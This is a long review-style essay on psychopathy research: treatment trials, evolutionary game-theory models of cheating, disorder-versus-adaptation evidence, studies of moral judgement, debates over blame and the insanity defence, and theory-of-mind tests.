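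In 2025 Peter Fonagy and colleagues published a much larger test of the same theory. They randomly assigned 313 men on probation in England and Wales, all with antisocial personality disorder, to ordinary probation or to probation plus a year of mentalisation-based treatment. This therapy teaches people to think about their own and other people's thoughts and feelings, particularly when they are angry. If better insight into others makes violent men more dangerous, the treatment should have increased aggression, but the treated men reported less aggression after a year than the men on ordinary probation. However, most men with the disorder score below 30 on the PCL-R, so the result is consistent with harm to a psychopathic minority. The main outcome also relied on the men's own accounts.

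Schema therapy targets emotions more directly. It treats coldness and bullying as defences that grew out of unmet childhood needs, and the therapist tries to reach the vulnerable emotions behind them. David Bernstein and colleagues randomly assigned 103 violent offenders in Dutch high-security hospitals to three years of schema therapy or the usual treatment. Both groups improved substantially, but the schema therapy group had fewer symptoms of personality disorder and moved faster towards supervised and unsupervised leave. These advantages were small to moderate. The researchers had selected the men for personality disorders, not psychopathy. Hospital staff also help decide who gets leave, so some of the old worry about patients charming their therapists remains.

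Studies of children give the clearest comparison between changes in conduct and changes in concern for others. Samantha Perlstein and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 studies of treatment for disruptive behaviour. Children with strong callous-unemotional traits improved in their behaviour about as much as other children, though they began and ended treatment with more problems. The average effect on the callous traits was only 0.09 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. In treatments that worked on parenting, the effect was 0.21, which is small but probably real. Most ratings of these traits come from parents and teachers, so a child who had only learned to apologise convincingly would be rated as improved.

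## Psychopathy as evolved strategy or disorder, 1995 to the present

Since the 1980s, some evolutionary psychologists have argued that psychopathy is not a disorder but a strategy that served psychopathic people's ancestors well. Therapists who try to make callous people kinder assume instead that something in them has gone wrong. The psychologist Linda Mealey gave the evolutionary argument its best-known form. If she was right, psychopathic people must understand others well enough to live by cheating them.

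### Mealey's cheaters

In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, Mealey (1995) first asked why people feel guilt, love and shame. She used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two farmers who promise to help with each other's harvest face this choice. Each gains by staying at home whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both stay at home than if they both help. A farmer who never helps, however, will soon find that nobody will deal with him. Mealey drew on the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer, who thought that social emotions protect people from this mistake because guilt makes cheating unpleasant straight away and visible feelings help others decide whom to trust.

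Once people rely on visible feelings, someone who can fake them can exploit that, but only while fakers are rare. If one in ten men on a dating site were a swindler, widows would stop sending money to men they met there. Under frequency-dependent selection, a trait spreads while it is rare and declines when it is common, so it settles at some share in between.

Mealey thought this process keeps a small, fixed share of "primary sociopaths" in every society. They inherit a temperament that leaves them almost without social emotions, and she expected them to come equally from all social classes. "Secondary sociopaths" have ordinary emotions but turn to cheating when poverty, bad parenting or rejection by other children leaves them unable to compete honestly. She expected their numbers to rise and fall with social conditions. She estimated that the two kinds together make up 3 to 4% of men and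 under 1% of women, using a broader diagnosis than a PCL-R score of 30.

### What keeps the share at 1 per cent

Andrew Colman, a psychologist at the University of Leicester, objected in *Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and mixed-strategy evolutionary equilibria* (1995) that Mealey had chosen the wrong game. If people meet at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, cheats do better than cooperators however many cheats there are, so cheats would take over the population. Colman proposed Chicken instead, which biologists call the hawk-dove game.

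In this game two animals want the same prize, worth V. A hawk fights for it and a dove gives way. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get V/2 each on average. Two hawks fight, and each is as likely to win V as to suffer an injury that costs C, so the average result is (V − C)/2. If hawks make up a share p of the population, the average results are:

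- for a hawk, p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- for a dove, (1 − p)V/2

Hawks and doves have equal average payoffs when p = V/C, so the stable share of hawks is the prize divided by the cost of losing a fight. For that share to be 1%, the cost must be 100 times the prize. With a prize of 1 and a cost of 100, hawks average about 0.75 and doves 0.50 when hawks are 0.5% of the population, so hawks increase. At 2%, hawks average slightly less than zero and doves 0.49, so hawks decline.

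A cost of 100 times the prize is very high when both are measured in descendants. Suppose each win gives a man 0.05 extra children on average, or one for every 20 wins. Losing would then have to mean five fewer children, which could be most of a lifetime's reproduction. At 4%, the top of Mealey's range for men, the cost would be 25 times the prize, or 1.25 children.

The cost has to be so high mainly because doves never hit back. Only other hawks hold a hawk in check, and he meets one in only one of every hundred encounters. Real swindlers have more to fear, from their victims' relatives, their employers and the police. Suppose that retaliation by ordinary people takes an average of 0.45V from a hawk each time he exploits a dove. The stable share becomes (V − 0.9V)/(C − 0.9V), and a share of 1% then requires a cost of only about 11 times the prize. But the share now depends heavily on how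 well people catch cheats, and it would double to 2% if the average penalty fell to 0.40V. That makes it harder to explain why the share would be the same in every society, unless genes change too slowly to follow differences in policing.

Colman and Wilson (1997), in *Antisocial personality disorder*, built a version of Chicken with many players to explain why the disorder stays about equally common in very different societies. Even such models leave out a good deal, including that people choose whom they deal with and that a swindler avoids fights while a hawk seeks them. The equation also holds equally whether 1% of people always play hawk or everyone plays hawk 1% of the time. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (2026) uses Prisoner's Dilemma experiments to argue for something like the second reading, in which people who generally cooperate act psychopathically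 a minority of the time. On that reading, the game theory gives no reason to expect a distinct group of psychopathic people.

### Three rival accounts

Some researchers regard psychopathy as a "fast" life strategy. On this theory, people who grow up amid danger and neglect cannot count on a long life, so they do better to have sex early, take risks and have many children without investing much in any of them. This resembles Mealey's account of secondary sociopathy, but it doesn't require cheaters to be rare, since most people might adopt the strategy in a harsh enough place.

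On another account, psychopathy is harmful and persists because new mutations keep replacing those that natural selection removes. If a harmful copy of some gene arises in one egg or sperm in 100,000 and carriers have 10% fewer children, new copies balance lost ones when about one person in 5,000 is a carrier. Fifty such genes would keep a condition at 1% without benefiting any carrier. Real traits usually depend on many genes with smaller effects, but the same balance applies.

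The usual definition of disorder in this debate comes from the philosopher Jerome Wakefield, who in 1992 defined a mental disorder as a harmful dysfunction, in which some internal mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do and the failure causes harm by the standards of the person's society. This account overlaps with the previous one, since a mutation can cause a dysfunction, but so can an infection or an injury. Cheating that evolved because it helped cheaters reproduce would not be a disorder in this sense, however much harm it did.

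| Account | Signs of disturbed development | Surviving children | Effect of a hard childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cheaters | No more than usual | About as many as other people | Small in the inherited group |
| Fast life strategy | No clear prediction | Early and many, with little care for each | Large |
| Harmful mutations | More than usual | Fewer | Small |
| Harmful dysfunction | Depends on which mechanism fails | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

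### Birth problems, lopsided bodies and left hands

People with conditions such as schizophrenia often show signs that something disturbed their brain's early development. In 2001 Martin Lalumière and colleagues looked for two such signs in offenders: complications at birth and small random differences between the left and right sides of the body. Offenders with higher psychopathy scores had fewer of both. Psychopathic offenders were about as symmetrical as men who were not offenders, while other offenders were less symmetrical.

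Left-handedness is another possible sign of disorder, though a weak one, since it mostly reflects chance events in development. It is more common in people with schizophrenia (d = 0.24). In *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 comparisons, with 1,818 participants, of how often psychopathic and other people are left-handed or use both hands. They worked out beforehand what each account predicted for each kind of sample. A positive d means that fewer of the psychopathic group were right-handed.

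| Sample | People | If an evolved strategy | If a disorder | Result (d) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 757 | No difference | Positive | 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.26 |
| Offenders | 966 | Negative | No difference | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |
| Mental health patients | 95 | No difference | Positive | −0.10 | −0.80 to 0.61 |

The community figure is the one they obtained after reducing the influence of a single large study. Without that adjustment it was 0.14.

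Pullman and colleagues concluded that the disorder account received no support and the strategy account received some. The table supports the strategy account less than their conclusion suggests. The range for community samples still includes an effect as large as the one for schizophrenia, and among offenders only the disorder account predicted no difference. Pullman and colleagues added that these predictions depend on how many people in each group had other mental illnesses, which most of the studies did not report.

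They also found that offenders who scored high on Factor 1, the interpersonal and affective items, were more often right-handed (d = −0.27), which would fit the view that psychopathy is an evolved strategy. But they found this only after removing an outlying study that had supplied 420 of the 626 participants. With that study included, the effect was 0.10 in the opposite direction.

A more basic problem is that a single mechanism can fail without any general disturbance of the brain. Cleckley compared psychopathy to colour blindness, in which one mechanism does not work as it should. Nobody expects colour-blind people to be left-handed or physically asymmetrical more often than others. If psychopathy is a similarly narrow fault in the response to distress, as James Blair proposed, these tests would miss it. Their results count against a broad, schizophrenia-like disturbance of development,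 and to some extent against a heavy load of harmful mutations, but not against dysfunction in general.

### Whether psychopathic offenders spare their relatives

If psychopathy evolved as a strategy for exploiting people, psychopaths should generally spare their relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2012), in *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy*, tested this with the files of 289 violent men assessed at the Penetanguishene hospital that had run the Social Therapy Unit. Thirty-two of the victims were parents, children or full siblings, nine were more distant blood relatives and 248 were unrelated. The higher a man's PCL-R score, the less closely related his victim tended to be.

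Psychopathic men were also less likely to have been living with relatives, which would give them fewer chances to attack one. When the researchers left out the 49 men who had lived with relatives, the association weakened and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.065). It held when they left out sexual assaults, so an aversion to incest could not explain it.

The comparison group may explain more. Krupp and colleagues note that mentally ill people are more likely than others to attack their families. The main analysis did not control for mental illness, so if the low-scoring group included more men who had attacked a relative while ill, psychopathic men would seem to spare their families only by comparison.

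Leedom and Almas (2012), in *Is psychopathy a disorder or an adaptation?*, objected that the study counted only the offence that brought each man to the hospital. In surveys and memoirs, wives and children of psychopathic men describe financial exploitation and emotional abuse as well as violence. These accounts come from people who were harmed and chose to report it, so they don't show how common such harm is, but they do show that a man with no recorded offence against his relatives can still mistreat them. Leedom and Almas also suggest that the help may go the other way, with less psychopathic relatives supporting the psychopathic one and so helping his genes survive.

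Critics of Krupp's group defend the disorder account on Wakefield's terms, arguing that psychopathic people's weak response to others' fear and distress is a mechanism failing to perform its function. Krupp's group replied in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder* (2013) that these critics had misunderstood the definition. However, a cheater would also need a weak response to distress. A brain scan or skin-conductance test can show that the response is weak, but not whether selection or a malfunction weakened it. For the same reason, the differences in brain structure reported in psychopathic people fit every account.

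Leedom and Almas also suggest that selection may have favoured the drive to dominate others, with psychopathy as a by-product. Anxiety might likewise come from a useful sense of danger without being useful itself.

### Children and heredity

If selection has kept cheaters at a stable share of the population, they should have about as many surviving children as everyone else, just as the two strategies in the hawk-dove game do equally well when their shares are stable. Advocates of the strategy account often cite studies in which people with higher psychopathy scores have more children. Taken at face value, though, these studies suggest that the traits are becoming more common. The mutation account predicts fewer children, so accurate counts of surviving children could distinguish it from the others.

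Studies have found different relations between psychopathy and number of children. *Is it good to be bad?* (2022), a review of the evolutionary evidence, describes some that found more children among people with higher psychopathy scores, one that found fewer, and others in which only the interpersonal traits were associated with having more. Some of the samples included people still young enough to have more children. The review also cites evidence that parents with strong psychopathic traits invest less in their children, so they may end up with fewer grandchildren than their number of children suggests. Contraception and prison have also changed the relation between sexual behaviour and family size, which makes modern family sizes a poor guide to the past.

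Twin studies give clearer results but are less useful for deciding between the accounts. Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Identical twins share practically all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary, so doubling the difference between the two groups' correlations on a trait gives a rough estimate of its heritability. If identical twins correlate 0.6 and fraternal twins 0.3, the heritability is about 0.6. Mealey estimated a heritability of about 0.6 for repeated property crime, using studies up to the early 1990s. She reported similar patterns for sociopathy, although researchers often diagnosed it partly from criminal records.

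The geneticist Wim Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, accused Mealey of overinterpreting this evidence. Later results have been more favourable to her view. In 2005 Essi Viding, Blair and colleagues studied seven-year-old twins in Britain, using teachers' ratings. Serious antisocial behaviour had a heritability of about 0.8 in children with strong callous-unemotional traits, compared with about 0.3 in other antisocial children. This looks like Mealey's two groups. It also counts against a fast strategy set off by hardship as the main explanation of callousness. So does the finding, cited by Pullman and colleagues, that a harsh home predicts bad conduct in ordinary children but not in callous ones. The fast strategy is more plausible for the impulsive offender who still feels guilt.

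High heritability, however, is consistent with psychopathy being either an evolved cheating strategy or the result of harmful mutations, because selection can act only on inherited differences and mutations are also inherited. Crusio (2004) argued in a commentary that at least one other hypothesis explains Mealey's data equally well.

Another objection to a complex inherited strategy is genetic, and John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had set it out in general terms in 1990. If cheating requires many genes working together, a cheater who has children with an ordinary partner will pass on only half of the set, and after a few generations the genes will no longer be inherited together. Mealey herself thought that many genes were involved. The best reply is that a cheater can use the same language, memory and knowledge of people as everyone else and differ only in feeling less guilt and concern, which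 many genes could affect by degrees.

### Why a cheater has to read minds

That reply works only if psychopathic people's other mental abilities are intact. A cheater who could not tell what his victims believed would soon lose them, and selection would not have kept such cheaters at a stable share of the population. Mealey therefore argued that primary sociopaths acquire an ordinary theory of mind but use it purely as a tool. Krupp and colleagues count evidence of intact theory of mind in psychopathic people as support for an evolved strategy. The strategy account requires intact theory of mind, but this evidence doesn't favour it over the disorder account, because a fault confined to emotion would also leave theory of mind intact. Evidence of a large deficit would be much more informative, because it would make the cheater strategy very implausible while leaving the disorder and mutation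 accounts viable.

It is less clear how well the cheater must read people. Mealey compared him to a professional gambler who goes by the odds. A 1970 experiment by Florence Geis and Marguerite Levy used a questionnaire that measures Machiavellianism, or willingness to manipulate others. High scorers were better than low scorers at guessing how particular people had answered the same questionnaire, because they guessed that everyone was about average. Low scorers could tell the more manipulative people from the less manipulative, but overestimated how trustworthy everyone was.

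Mealey predicted that sociopaths would do well against a succession of strangers and badly when they had to pick a reliable partner. The two Prisoner's Dilemma studies of sociopaths that she knew of could not test this, because they had paired sociopaths only with one another. If she was right, a cheater who preyed on lonely widows could do well with a sound general idea of how they behave and a poor grasp of any particular widow. Her theory would then be compatible with sociopaths doing somewhat poorly on tests that ask what one person in a story feels, as long as they could still predict what most people would do.

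## Whether psychopathic people know right from wrong, 1995 to the present

A cheater who lives among strangers has to predict what will outrage them, so he needs to know their moral rules as well as their feelings. Cleckley thought his patients could recite those rules without understanding them. Courts face a similar question when a defendant pleads insanity, and since the 1990s psychologists have used experiments to test whether psychopathic people know right from wrong.

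"Knowing right from wrong" can mean several things. A man who swindles a widow may be able to recite the rule against lying to people who trust you. He may also be able to apply it to a new case, such as a charity that stages its photographs of hungry children. Asked why the lie is wrong, he may mention what it does to the widow, or he may mention only the police. He may also consider the lie wrong himself, beyond knowing that other people do. An atheist who has studied Catholic teaching can recite its rules, apply them to new cases and give the official reasons, and still see nothing wrong with eating meat on a Friday in Lent.

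### The moral/conventional task

Psychologists who study children have a simple way to test whether a child is only reciting rules. They describe a pupil who hits another pupil and one who talks in class, and ask whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, reports that children as young as three reliably say that talking would be fine with the teacher's permission but hitting would still be wrong. Psychologists call hitting a moral transgression and talking in class a conventional one. They also ask how serious each act is and why it is wrong. People usually say that hitting is wrong because it hurts someone, and talking because it is against the rules.

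The task therefore tests whether someone can apply a distinction and give a reason that mentions the victim, but it is a poor test of whether they have a morality at all. Levy, a philosopher, points out that an act often meets some of the task's criteria for a moral wrong but not others. Pinching someone hurts, but it is less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. Boxers may waive the rule against punching. Someone who believes that acts are wrong because God forbids them thinks all of morality depends on an authority, but we would not call them amoral.

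### Blair's patients

In 1995 James Blair gave the task to adults. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, they were psychiatric hospital patients legally classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder". That English legal category was much broader than Hare's definition of psychopathy, so Blair used the PCL-R to pick out ten psychopathic patients and ten others. On his theory of the violence inhibition mechanism, a child who responds weakly to other people's distress never learns to distinguish hitting from breaches of etiquette. He therefore expected the psychopathic men to say that hitting would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

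The psychopathic men instead tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, whoever permitted it, and so treated talking in class like hitting. The other patients distinguished the two. Later accounts often reverse this result. In *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, which compares the responsibility of psychopathic people with that of AI systems, Nerantzi (2025) writes that for psychopaths "all transgressions are conventional". This is wrong about their answers on authority, but it has some basis in the reasons they gave. The psychopathic men mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other patients did, and Nerantzi quotes one reply to why it is wrong to hit a child: "It's not socially acceptable".

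The psychopathic men said that talking in class was wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they wanted to be released and were showing how much they respected rules. Levy notes that their answers could equally mean that they regard every rule as a moral one. Blair's explanation also doesn't account for why the comparison patients answered differently, since they were locked up too and had the same reason to look reformed. Those patients may have realised that admitting a teacher can allow talking would not hurt their chances of release. If the psychopathic men didn't realise this, they misjudged how their answers would sound to the listener. Or they may have been keener to impress. The study had only ten men in each group, too few to show which explanation is right.

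The shortage of reasons about victims fits the theory better, but people can fail to volunteer a reason without being unable to think of one. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, also object that Blair used stories written for children, and that young people with psychopathic traits who were given the task mostly erred in the other direction, calling the acts permissible. It is hard to see why the same emotional deficit would make boys too lenient and men too strict.

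### Removing the reason to look good

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that offenders could not do well by condemning everything. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of transgressions, told them that half the acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to say which. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but his IQ did.

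However, Levy reports that offenders with higher scores on the checklist's affective facet did worse. This facet ought to matter if Blair is right, and the total score can easily hide its influence. The finding needs replication because it concerns one facet out of four in a single sample.

Levy has two objections to treating the main result as proof of moral knowledge. The first is that the researchers told the offenders how many acts belonged in each category. If the list had sixteen acts, a man who recognised only the eight that involve hurting people could put the rest in the other category and get a perfect score. In Blair's version he would have had to judge each act separately. The second, more serious objection is that the offenders had to work out how other people classify the acts. An anthropologist can learn which acts a village considers wrong without agreeing. On this reading,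 the task tests whether offenders can apply a society's rules to cases, not whether they themselves think the acts are wrong.

Levy says that Aharoni and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people have intact moral knowledge. In their own summary, they more cautiously say there are insufficient data to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

### Dilemmas and the claim that psychopaths don't care

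"Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care", the title of a paper by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, has become a popular summary of psychopathy. They tested 14 psychopathic patients and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, using a PCL-R cut-off of 26, along with 35 men with no convictions. Each man read 21 dilemmas, most of them similar to those Koenigs and Young had given to patients with vmPFC damage.

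Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to three groups of men, one of them psychopathic. All three groups were more willing to kill one person to save several by flipping a switch than with their own hands, and the groups did not differ significantly. The psychopathic men also scored about the same as the others on a questionnaire with questions such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend. But their levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly during a standard stress test, as the other men's did. Cima and colleagues concluded that people can judge dilemmas without a normal emotional response, and that psychopathic people know right from wrong but do not care.

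The study's evidence that psychopathic men know right from wrong is weaker than it sounds. With 14 psychopathic and 35 unconvicted men, it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (d = 0.5) between them. In 8 of the 11 dilemmas where a hands-on killing would benefit other people, the psychopathic men accepted the killing more often on average than the comparison groups, and in four of these the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. That pattern might be chance, or it might be a real difference that the study was too small to confirm. The men were also asked "Would you X?", and the answer may not match a man's moral judgment, since he can say he would do something he thinks is wrong or could never do something he thinks is right.

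Cima and colleagues used the questionnaire partly to check that the psychopathic men were not lying about the dilemmas. This check is weak because anyone can tell that keeping promises is the approved answer.

There is even less evidence for "don't care", because the experiment didn't measure whether the men cared about right and wrong. The stress test measured how a man reacts to pressure on himself. The remaining evidence is that the psychopathic men had committed serious crimes, but so had the 23 other offenders, who gave the same answers. If committing a crime despite knowing right from wrong showed that a person does not care, the title would apply to nearly every prisoner with an ordinary conscience.

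Studies that measure judgement and choice separately give more direct evidence. In 2013 Sébastien Tassy and colleagues gave dilemmas to 102 French students, and found that those with stronger psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would do but made similar judgements about what was acceptable. The "know but don't care" view predicts this pattern, although the evidence comes from students, nearly nine in ten of them women, answering questionnaires about hypothetical trolley dilemmas.

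### Pooling the studies of moral judgement

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 27 samples with 4,376 participants. They covered dilemmas and tests of moral reasoning, but not the moral/conventional task. The reasoning tests derive from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife and scored the reasons they gave. Fear of punishment ranked at the lowest stage of moral development, and an appeal to a universal principle such as the value of life ranked at the highest. In the table, a positive correlation means people with more psychopathic traits tended to give less typical or less advanced answers.

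| Samples pooled | Number | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 0.14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 |
| Tests of moral reasoning | 11 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Published studies | 20 | 0.18 |
| Unpublished studies | 7 | 0.03 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the differences between people. The results also varied widely. The correlation was −0.41 among 90 inmates in one unpublished thesis, meaning the more psychopathic men tended to reason better, and 0.59 among ten inmates in another. Marshall and colleagues concluded that there is little support for a pronounced moral deficit, and that psychopathic people may understand morality but lack concern for it.

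The analysis provides limited evidence about clinically psychopathic people for two reasons. Only eight of the samples, totalling 344 people, were assessed with the PCL-R or a related checklist. The rest completed questionnaires, and most were students or members of the public. Marshall and colleagues also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as the atypical answer, although a utilitarian philosopher would give that answer on principle. A higher score on the dilemmas may therefore reflect a different moral view, indifference to the person sacrificed, or less reluctance to harm someone with one's own hands, none of which is ignorance of right and wrong.

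On the most common test of moral reasoning, people with more psychopathic traits put less weight on reasons based on universal principles (r = −0.22) and slightly more on reasons based on personal interest (r = 0.11). Marshall and colleagues also pooled nine samples that had completed a questionnaire about which considerations matter to their moral judgements. Psychopathic traits were associated with less concern about harm (r = −0.26), fairness (r = −0.17), purity (r = −0.15) and authority (r = −0.14), but not significantly with concern about group loyalty. The association with harm was the largest, as Blair's theory predicts, but it wasn't significantly larger than the others. People with these traits may know that others condemn cruelty and be reporting only that it bothers them less.

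Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that dilemmas are the wrong test because they test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling. They asked people from the community separately about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress, and found that psychopathic traits did affect judgements about causing distress. High scorers also admitted to more bullying and threats. The study leaves open whether they bully because they see little wrong with it or came to see little wrong with it after they had started.

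In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, the four PCL-R facets, which measure different parts of psychopathy, had contrasting relations with moral decisions. This could explain why studies that use total scores disagree. Marshall and colleagues describe an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders in which men who scored higher on the affective facet, which covers emotional coldness, appealed to advanced moral principles more often. Men who scored higher on the other three facets did so less often. But the sample was very small, and the result is hard to reconcile with the sorting task, where the affective facet predicted worse performance.

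The PCL-R manual takes a firmer position. Palo Alto University's digest lists an impaired capacity for moral reasoning among the deficiencies it attributes to psychopathic people. In 2020 Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed the research on people assessed with Hare's checklists and concluded that it does not support the belief that high scorers are "without conscience". The studies they reviewed were largely tests of moral judgement like those above. A normal score on such a test is weak evidence of a working conscience, because conscience also includes guilt and a reluctance to do what one judges wrong. The review is a good reason to stop telling courts that science has shown these people to have no conscience, but it gives much less support to the claim that their consciences are normal.

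### Their own standards and other people's

The hardest distinction to test is between considering an act wrong and knowing that others do, because someone who wants to make a good impression will give the same answer in either case. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study of American workers designed to test it. One group said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and another said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits answer unusually only because they misunderstand what society condemns, the traits should be related to the answers equally strongly in both groups. If they understand society's view and merely disagree with it, the traits should be related to the answers only when people give their own view.

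The result was somewhere in between, and both factors seemed to play a part. This counts against the claim that psychopathic people "know perfectly well", and also against the idea that ignorance explains everything. The finding applies to degrees of psychopathic traits among online workers. Using the same design with prisoners who score above 30 would test the strong claim better than any of the dilemma studies.

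### Whether they deserve blame

Philosophers who would excuse psychopathic people usually argue that it is unfair to blame someone for ignoring reasons he cannot grasp. Levy argues that a psychopathic man can know that hitting is against the rules without believing that the victim's distress is what makes it wrong. His violence then expresses less ill will than the same act by someone who believes this. Levy says it is comparable, at most, to harming an animal that is not a person. The argument depends on a prediction that psychopathic people will deny that some moral rules bind them once they have no reason to pretend. It doesn't depend on motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation.

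Levy adds a second argument, about mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future. He thinks psychopathic people are so poor at this that they do not understand what it is to be a person, and so cannot intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer. This is easier to believe of an impulsive man who drifts between jobs and prison than of an investment fraudster who exploits a widow's fear of a lonely old age, because the fraudster has some grasp of her future.

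In "The Trouble with Psychopaths" (2011), Gary Watson accepts that a psychopathic man's cruelty is truly his own and that we can rightly call him cruel. But Watson thinks that holding someone accountable means making a demand on him as a member of the moral community, which makes no sense if he cannot recognise anyone's standing to demand things of him. David Shoemaker similarly argues that someone who lacks the empathy to see another person's feelings as a reason is not accountable for slighting that person, though his actions still reveal a bad character. Shoemaker has also criticised basing this debate on the moral/conventional task, arguing that the distinction is too muddled to support it.

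Heidi Maibom replied to arguments of this kind in 2008 by describing psychopathic people as bad rather than mad. She thinks people can reach deep moral understanding by routes other than empathy, and Nerantzi quotes her view that excusing the bad "would contravene the entire point of our legal system". Matthew Talbert, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, argues that a failure to be moved can itself deserve blame. If a man sees that his lie will ruin a widow and counts this as no reason against telling it, he has treated her as someone who doesn't matter, and she can reasonably resent that. To deserve her resentment, he needs to understand only what will happen to her.

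Part of this dispute is about what blame is for. If blame is a demand, it can only be directed at someone capable of answering it, but if it is a response to contempt, the person need only have shown contempt. No experiment will settle that question. But Watson's and Shoemaker's arguments also depend on the factual premise that psychopathic people *cannot* respond to moral reasons, and the evidence for that is poor. The average differences in moral judgement are small, and studies of empathy and fear have found that responses often grow when an experimenter directs people's attention. Someone who responds less readily than others to another person's suffering is like someone with a bad temper, who may deserve somewhat less blame but not a complete excuse. The arguments may still fit the few extreme cases that Abigail Marsh describes.

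### Psychopathy and the insanity defence

Most insanity rules in the English-speaking world go back to the case of Daniel M'Naghten, who killed the British prime minister's secretary in 1843. Under the rules that judges drew up after his acquittal, a defendant is insane if a disease of the mind prevented him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. An English appeal court decided in *R v Windle* (1952) that "wrong" means against the law. A psychopathic man who hides the evidence plainly knows that his act was illegal. In England, that knowledge is enough to hold him responsible, whether or not he understands why the law exists.

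The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), which influenced many states, looks more generous because it excuses a defendant who lacks substantial capacity to "appreciate" the wrongfulness of his conduct. But its drafters excluded psychopathy by adding that mental disease does not include an abnormality "manifested only by repeated criminal or otherwise antisocial conduct". A lawyer might answer that Cleckley's patients also showed shallow emotion and an inability to love, so crime was not the only sign. Canadian law also uses the word "appreciate", but in *Kjeldsen* (1981) the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the defence for a psychopathic man convicted of murder. The Court held that he had to be able to understand the physical consequences of his act, but did not have to feel remorse.

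Stephen Morse, an American law professor, argued in 2008 that severely psychopathic people should have an excuse for crimes that violate other people's moral rights, because the threat of punishment is the only reason they can see not to commit them. Marshall and colleagues think their results raise questions about proposals to excuse psychopathic people for defective moral understanding. The results do raise questions about excusing them as a class, but an average of small effects can't rule out a severe incapacity in a particular defendant. An excuse might also help that defendant less than it seems, since an insanity verdict can lead to years in a secure hospital.

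English law allows a partial excuse for murder. In *R v Byrne* (1960), doctors called the defendant a sexual psychopath, and the Court of Appeal reduced his murder conviction to manslaughter because he found his impulses very difficult or impossible to control. The court did not base its decision on whether he knew right from wrong, and it left his life sentence in place.

At sentencing, psychopathy more often counts against the defendant. Palo Alto University reports that a belief that he lacks empathy can be used to justify a more restrictive sentence. That makes sense if the sentence is meant to protect the public and the trait predicts danger. It is much harder to justify as extra punishment, because Levy, Watson and Shoemaker would blame him less for the same supposed inability to care.

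## Tests of reading other minds, 1996 to the present

Matthew Talbert's argument for blaming a swindler who lies to a widow requires only that the swindler understood what the lie would do to her. In 1996, psychologists began testing whether psychopathic people have this kind of understanding. They first used short stories and photographs, and mostly found no weakness. But several of the tests were so easy that only a severe weakness would have shown up. Later researchers also asked whether psychopathic people think about other people's minds when nobody tells them to.

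### Stories and photographs of eyes

In 1996 James Blair and colleagues compared 25 psychopathic people with 25 others on stories in which characters do not mean what they say. The psychologist Francesca Happé had written such stories for autistic people, some of whom learn to pass simpler tests. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such measures, gives an example in which a mother brings her daughter her favourite meal, gets no thanks and says that this is what she calls politeness. The participant has to say whether the remark was true and why the mother made it. Under one common scheme, an answer gets two points if it explains both what the mother thinks and what she feels, and one point if the explanation is partial.

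The psychopathic group did as well as the others, but adults without autism find these stories easy. Even JS, the brain-injured engineer who could not tell when people would be angry, got full marks on a similar set, so a good score is poor evidence that someone's social understanding is sound. *Emotion Recognition and Perspective Taking*, a study of imprisoned adolescents, reports that many perspective-taking tests have this problem when used with teenagers and adults. Psychologists call it a ceiling effect because the scores bunch near the maximum.

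The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test is better at distinguishing among high scorers. The revised version has 36 photographs with four words to choose from for each, so guessing yields about 9 correct answers, while most adults get about 26. In 2003, Richell, Blair and colleagues found that psychopathic people did as well on it as a comparison group. In a later study, 39 psychopathic offenders also scored normally when experimenters limited how long they could look at each picture, and they did not see more hostility in the eyes than other people. If the test measures only the recognition of emotions, though, these results provide little evidence about whether psychopathic people can work out what someone believes or intends.

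Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy*, gave the Eyes test to 204 inmates of a Spanish prison. One clinician rated all of them on the PCL-R and on a second instrument that puts less weight on antisocial behaviour. Neither total score predicted how well the inmates did. Inmates who scored higher on the PCL-R's lifestyle facet, which covers impulsiveness and irresponsibility, did slightly better, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for age. Older inmates did worse (r = −0.26).

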